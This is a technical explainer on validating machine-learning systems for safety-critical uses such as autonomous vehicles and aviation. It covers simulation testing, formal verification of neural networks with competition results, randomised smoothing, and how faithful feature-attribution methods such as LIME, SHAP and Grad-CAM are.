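In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the vehicle being tested to drive dangerously at critical moments and normally otherwise. They weighted the results to correct for the extra danger, and could then estimate the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. This would greatly shorten the twelve and a half years of test driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

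### Whether simulated failures occur in reality

The most direct evidence of whether simulated test results hold for a real car comes from running the same scenarios in both settings. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) searched a simulator for dangerous encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, then repeated a selection on a test track with a real car and a dummy. The track result matched the simulation for 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe.

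There were few track tests, so the percentages are rough. They suggest that simulation is a good way to choose what to test in reality, since unsafe behaviour was about nine times as common in the scenarios the simulator had marked as unsafe as in those it had marked as safe. But about one in fifteen of the scenarios marked as safe turned out to be unsafe. That is far too many for a requirement like Pai's of 2 failures in 10,000, so successful simulations can't replace real tests there. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with its simulated twin under distorted and deliberately misleading inputs. There too, many test results carried over, but important differences remained.

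Generated test images may no longer show what their labels say. If a tool distorts a 3 until it looks like an 8, for example, a network that classifies it as an 8 has not made a mistake. Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five tools that generate test images. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images as valid but agreed with human judges only 78% of the time, and even valid images did not always keep their original label.

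Image generators have since improved a great deal. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used them to redraw a driving simulator's images with weather and surroundings that the simulator did not offer. A second network checked that the road had stayed in the same place, and wrongly accepted as few as 3% of the images. The driving system failed in some of the new conditions, although it had coped with the original ones. Engineers can test more conditions this way, but even a plausible image of snow may differ from what a real camera would record.

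EASA prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, where collecting real data would be dangerous. When a model fails in simulation, it makes sense to try to reproduce a sample of the failures with real equipment. If they recur, engineers can add similar cases to the training data or exclude the conditions from the ODD. Either way, they can no longer use the same cases as independent evidence. EASA warns that changing the data or the training can invalidate the test set and require a new one. The new test set should include new examples of the condition that caused the failure, because a retrained model may have learned the old examples without learning to handle the condition.

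## Proving properties over whole regions of input

A model can pass every test and still fail on an input that lies between two tested ones. For small enough networks, formal verification can cover these untested inputs. Engineers specify a region of inputs and a property that the output must have, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. The program finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property), or runs out of time.

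Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. Suppose a model $f$ gives each possible answer $i$ a score $f_i$ and picks the highest. It is locally robust at an input $x$ if no small change to $x$ alters its answer:

$$\forall x': \; \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_i f_i(x') = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single number in the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 2, the region contains every image in which each pixel value is within 2 of its original value. The formula doesn't require the answer to be right, so a model can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer throughout the region.

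Other properties cover a large part of the ODD. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, and gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice. The system picks the lowest. One property is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away:

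$$\forall x \in D: \; \rho(x) \ge \rho_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\min_i f_i(x) = \text{clear of conflict}$$

Here $D$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\rho_0$ is the chosen distance. Unlike an error rate, such a proof doesn't depend on the operational profile.

### Bounds and branches

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the proofs work. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and let

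$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The simplest method calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. $h_2$ also lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2.

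The true maximum is 1, because $y$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The interval method overestimates the maximum because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated, although they can never both be positive.

Suppose engineers need to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The bound of 2 is too loose to prove this, but it isn't a counterexample, since no input reaches it. The program splits the region in two. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The same argument with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped covers the other half and completes the proof. This method, called branch-and-bound, calculates a bound, splits the region if the bound is too loose, and repeats until every piece passes or one yields a counterexample.

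A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel because the linear bounds, unlike the intervals, record how each neuron depends on the inputs. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds through the whole network and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately.

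Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so splitting on all $n$ ReLUs in a network gives up to $2^n$ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, many neurons stay on one side of zero throughout a small region and need no split. More neurons may need splitting in a larger region, so the computation required depends on the region as well as the network.

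A program can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture gives 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues then verified properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets candidate solutions violate the ReLU rule at some neurons and repairs these violations one at a time. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when repairs are not enough.

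They proved, among other things, that certain networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness at selected inputs. Individual runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The same properties are now a standard problem set in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning tool completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

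The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter, so engineers can simulate it and decide whether the network is dangerous or the property was too strict. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a finding from Collins Aerospace, which analysed a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction if it was closer than 2,750 metres. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

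These properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft collide depends on successive pieces of advice and on how the aircraft respond, so proving that they stay apart also requires a model of their motion. Some tools, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse a network together with the system it controls.

Engineers can go further if the network replaces a function $g$ that they already know, for instance to save memory. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes how to divide the whole input space into regions $B_k$ and prove for each one that

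$$\forall x \in B_k: \; |f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta$$

If every region passes, this proves without sampling that the error is at most $\delta$ everywhere. But the method works only with a few inputs and a known $g$, and no such function exists for recognising a pedestrian.

### How far the tools have come

VNN-COMP had 16 regular problem sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026. The 2026 sets contained 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 92%.

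| Network | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Bearing life (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

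The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use calculations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The percentages also don't show how robust the networks are, because designers removed the easy problems from several sets.

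Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share of correct and robust answers is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For changes of up to 8 levels, a second network had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary training gives accuracies above 95% on these pictures, so networks trained for provable robustness are currently much less accurate.

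The proofs also need checking. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The designers had removed images with known counterexamples from this set, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT lost points for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. It would be unwise to base a safety case on ACT's 77 additional proofs without checking them with a second tool. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

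Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result, so a network in use can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. In the competition, some counterexamples satisfied the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The organisers gave them full points but did not let them overturn another tool's proof. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than necessary, or by using a tool that accounts for it, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

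### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how such proofs could support certification. Their study, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so an error doesn't immediately endanger a flight.

The network receives a series of sensor readings and returns a number, so the researchers could not define stability as an unchanged answer. They required instead that small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the estimate:

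$$\forall x': \; \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

They also checked monotonicity, which roughly means that readings with more signs of wear must not lengthen the estimated life. Kirov and Rollini released the networks and properties for others to test in *Benchmark* (2024). In the competition's version, between 2 and 16 readings can change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

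Aviation engineers normally rule out unintended behaviour in software partly by tracing each line of code to a requirement. Cofer considers this tracing irrelevant for neural networks. ForMuLA instead linked each kind of proof to an objective in EASA's guidance. For example, a stability proof would be evidence that the trained model meets the stability objective, and other proofs would support objectives on robustness and intended behaviour. According to EASA, the study, which did not certify a product, identified some formal methods as efficient means of compliance with such objectives.

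The network must be stable for all permitted readings. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) approximates this requirement with a set of local properties around the points of the test dataset, and leaves calculating the quality of the approximation to future work. The proofs therefore cover many small regions, and any claim of stability between them still depends on the test data being representative.

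Cofer thinks proofs could support even the most safety-critical uses of small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but not yet of networks that process images. The aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov gave the keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* in 2026.

### Randomised smoothing

Branch-and-bound has to analyse the inside of a network, which becomes expensive for large ones. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network many times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They replace the network $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the answer that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

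$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr(f(x+\eta)=c), \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is greater than one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change to $x$ shorter than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The formula works because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly changed version have largely overlapping distributions, so the votes cannot change abruptly, whatever $f$ is.

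With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. Engineers cannot calculate $p$ exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. The certificate is probabilistic, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misleading sample makes the radius too large.

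Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the unaltered images, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, so the deployed system has to classify many noisy copies of each image, which may be too slow for a car or an aircraft.

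A radius of 0.5 is also smaller than it seems. It allows one colour value to change by half its range, but if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture, each can change by only 0.0013, or a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

### From pixels to fog and camera movement

A proof that covers changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel does not apply if a passing cloud darkens every pixel by 3 levels, and fog changes an image far more than that. A requirement to detect all pedestrians in fog covers images with almost no pixel values in common. Nobody can write down the region these images form, because no formula relates fog to pixel values.

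Proving local robustness around 10,000 photographs of pedestrians in fog would not close this gap, because the next photograph would almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 regions. Certified accuracy is therefore still an ordinary test result with a stricter definition of success. It is useful evidence that a model withstands faint sensor noise or deliberate changes of a few pixel levels, but weak evidence about how it will perform in new weather.

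Researchers have therefore tried to define regions by meaningful changes to the input. Brightness is the easiest case. Engineers can add a first layer that adds the same number $b$ to every pixel, then verify the network over a range of $b$. The region has only one dimension, so the range can be much wider than 2 levels. This assumes that light changes equally everywhere, but a setting sun also moves the shadows.

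Rotation is harder because each pixel's value depends on the angle in a complicated way. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) calculate linear bounds on each pixel's value over a range of angles. Their method treats the scene as a flat picture, but turning a camera sideways also changes which objects hide others.

Four of the problem sets in VNN-COMP 2026 use more elaborate descriptions of change. The results below are those of α,β-CROWN.

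| What varies | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | What engineers must also assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle in a room | 93 | 6 | 1 | The 3D model of the room matches what the camera sees |
| Slant of a handwritten digit | 64 | 8 | 0 | A generator produces every realistic slant |
| Distance to a car ahead, and its surroundings | 8 | 12 | 1 | A generator draws the car at the right distance |
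| Position and heading of a taxiing aircraft, and its surroundings | 59 | 1 | 0 | A generator produces every view the camera could have |

In the first set, the camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Covering one centimetre of forward movement would take 500 such regions. Covering a centimetre of sideways movement as well would take 250,000, if the regions were equally narrow in that direction. The method also gives each pixel its own range over the movement, which adds combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, and a counterexample could be one of these.

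The other three sets use a generative model, a network that produces an image from a few numbers. Engineers connect it to the network they want to verify and treat the two as one network. For the taxiing aircraft, the combined network has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the error in heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that control the surroundings in the image. A tool can then prove a property for every position in a stated range, although the controller takes images as input. Here the property is that the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler linear formula, which engineers can use to analyse how the aircraft moves.

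This comes much closer to a claim about operating conditions, but the claim depends on the generator. If the generator never produces images of another aircraft on the taxiway or a wet surface, the proof doesn't cover those conditions. Counterexamples are also ambiguous. In the third set, a second network estimates the distance to the car in the generated image, and a mismatch could mean that this network estimated the distance wrongly or that the generator put the car in the wrong place.

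The same problem arises with text in another set, safeNLP, which represents each sentence by 30 numbers and takes the smallest box containing several rewordings of it. The tools proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to 662, but many points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence.

Engineers can test a generator's coverage by taking real images from the taxiway, searching for the settings that best reproduce each one, and counting the images that no setting reproduces well enough. If 300 randomly chosen images all pass, the engineers can be 95% confident that the generator misses fewer than about 1% of the images in use. The proof holds for every image the generator can produce, but a claim about the real taxiway must also allow for that 1% and for any difference between a real image and its closest reproduction.

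## Explaining single outputs by feature attribution

An explanation could still provide some evidence where proofs cannot cover a move to another hospital. If engineers knew that a pneumonia network relied only on signs of disease in the lungs, they would have some reason to expect it to work at hospitals they had not sampled.

Feature attribution is a popular kind of explanation that gives each input feature a share of the credit for one output. For an X-ray, the features are pixels or patches of the image, and the result is usually a heat map. An attribution can support a claim of adequacy only if it accurately reflects how the model produced the output and the credited features predict the answer throughout the ODD. Judging whether the features do so requires medical knowledge rather than knowledge of the network. A metal token or a chest drain, for example, would not meet this condition.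 Each attribution covers only one output, so engineers need many of them before they can conclude anything about the model as a whole.

### LIME

The obvious way to test whether a feature matters is to remove it and see if the output changes. But a network needs a complete input, so the removed feature has to be replaced with something. Much of the difference between attribution methods is in the replacement they use.

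Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For an image $x$, LIME divides the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels and makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of segments greyed out. It runs the model $f$ on every copy $z$ and then fits a simple linear formula $g$ that predicts the model's output from the list $z'$ of segments that remain:

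$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that are more like the original. LIME limits the formula to a few segments, say ten, and their coefficients are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test messages. The attributions showed that it relied heavily on words with no connection to religion, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the unrelated words was less accurate on the test messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

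LIME could find this shortcut because it consisted of words, and LIME works on text by removing words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that removing segments of an image cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", since the sepia tone is in every segment. The same would apply to the colour-inverted X-rays from Mount Sinai.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

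$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive division of the credit that has this property, gives missing features no credit, and never reduces a feature's credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

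This uniqueness holds only once $v$ is fixed, and $v$ can be defined in more than one way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Input $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ is always a copy of it. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

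Analysts can remove a feature independently, by replacing it with a random value from the data regardless of the known feature's value, or conditionally, by drawing only from values that occur together with the known feature's value.

| Features known | Expected output, independent removal | Expected output, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
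| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent removal, $x_1$ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. With conditional removal, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature's credit is its average over the two orders, which is 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used independent removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent removal is the right definition, because conditional removal assigns credit to a feature the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that the different versions give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless.

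The choice between conditional and independent removal matters a great deal for shortcuts. Suppose $x_1$ is a hospital's metal token and $x_2$ is a sign of disease, and the two always appear together in the data. If a model outputs $x_1$, conditional removal gives each feature a credit of 0.25, although the model uses only the token. It gives the same credits for a model that outputs $x_2$ and for one that outputs the average of the two. These three models agree on every input in the data, so their test scores are identical. Their outputs differ only when one feature appears without the other, as might happen at a new hospital. Independent removal distinguishes the models by giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ credits of 0.5 and 0 for the first, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third.

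Independent removal is therefore better for testing whether a model relies on a shortcut. But it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a token without the disease. This does no harm with two binary inputs, but an X-ray with a patch inserted from another X-ray may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then mostly reflect how unusual the image is. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third definition, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another and separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect.

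Correlated features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its experiments, the order of two equally important features flipped about half the time. Its analysis finds no advantage in using conditional removal instead.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

For neural networks, engineers can also use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes. The gradient alone can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of 0 even though it is the only input.

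Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a credit of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, far fewer than the evaluations needed to compute Shapley values for an image.

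For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. The first factor in the formula is then zero for every pixel that is black in the input, so these pixels get no credit however the network uses them. Air looks black on an X-ray, so if a network correctly recognises a collapsed lung by the air around it, the pixels showing that air could get little credit. A white baseline would produce a different map for the same network.

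Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, needs no baseline. It applies to convolutional networks, whose later layers consist of grids $A^k$ that record where in the picture certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers and calculates how strongly the score $y^c$ for an answer $c$ depends on each grid, averaged over the grid's $Z$ cells. It then adds up the grids with these weights:

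$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes evidence against the answer, so the map marks only evidence for it. In two of the standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 pixels across on an image 224 pixels wide. This may be too coarse to separate a token from a letter printed next to it.

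### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on the given input. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers have looked for indirect tests.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced an image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

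Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the credits became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of the bird in one test image stayed visible. Someone who looked only at the map could easily have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

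The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test on them. In a photograph of a single bird, the bird's outline may be both the easiest thing to mark and the right one. It seems fair to treat the randomisation test as a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the parameters and still be wrong.

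Other tests remove features and measure how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the features with the most credit are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. If an explanation is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small. A third measure, infidelity, compares the changes in output that the credits predict with the actual changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

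For example, suppose a network reports pneumonia if it sees either a token or a shadow on the lung, and an X-ray contains both. An explanation that names only the token does perfectly on sufficiency, because the token alone keeps the score high. It fails completely on comprehensiveness, because the shadow keeps the score unchanged when the token is deleted. Both results are useful. The sufficiency result indicates that healthy patients with a token will cause false alarms, and the comprehensiveness result is evidence that the network would have found this case without the token. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

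These tests also need a replacement for the deleted features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of replacement strongly affects which attribution method scores best. Checking that the credits add up correctly doesn't help either, because methods designed to have this property pass automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests changing the model instead. It calls an attribution faithful only if the credits predict the effects of removing features and the model was trained on inputs with features removed in the same way. Gradients fail this standard because they describe only tiny changes, and ordinary removal methods fail it because the model was not trained on such inputs. Training a model on partly masked inputs would meet the second condition, but engineers have to plan for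 this before training.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a language model and measured the effects. The importance that SHAP assigned to the features correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26 to 0.28, and the sign of a feature's SHAP value did not reliably predict the direction of its effect.

An attribution can be perfectly faithful and still be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose output changes only in steps. Its gradient is correctly zero almost everywhere, so it cannot be used to locate the steps.

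### When methods disagree

Engineers might hope to settle on an explanation by running several methods and keeping what the results have in common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered conflicting explanations. The researchers then measured how much the explanations from six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, have in common.

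The researchers trained a neural network on criminal defendants' records, which had just seven features, and compared how the methods ranked those features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in the same position.

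On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but both worked with the same large segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it limits the output at every point on the line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

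Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two methods that remove the same segments will share any error that the removal causes. Counting how many methods agree is therefore a poor substitute for deciding which question to answer with the attribution.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the newsgroup example, people could see at once that "Posting" was a bad reason. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attributions reveal shortcuts more generally. The researchers trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave all images of one class a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

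They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to the tagged class, and as ignoring the tag if fewer than 10% switched. They then compared each network's heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity for tagged images, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

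| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog pictures, the gradient map was closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Every method did poorly at showing the network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

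The most important case for adequacy is when engineers don't know about the shortcut and have only images without it. For this case, the researchers compared maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from networks that did not, and concluded that the maps give no clear warning of the shortcut. Their figures leave some doubt about this, because on the hand X-rays the similarity between the two kinds of map was below 0.4 for three of the four methods, which is weak on their own scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such comparisons and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But engineers rarely have a second network that they know to be free of the shortcut, and a difference between two maps would not show that a tag was the cause.

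Feature attribution can assign importance only to what is in the input. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. Grad-CAM could not show the cause of the error when applied to a misclassified image without the patch. Similarly, a network that detects collapsed lungs by the presence of chest drains would miss patients without drains, and heat maps of their X-rays could not mark the missing drain.

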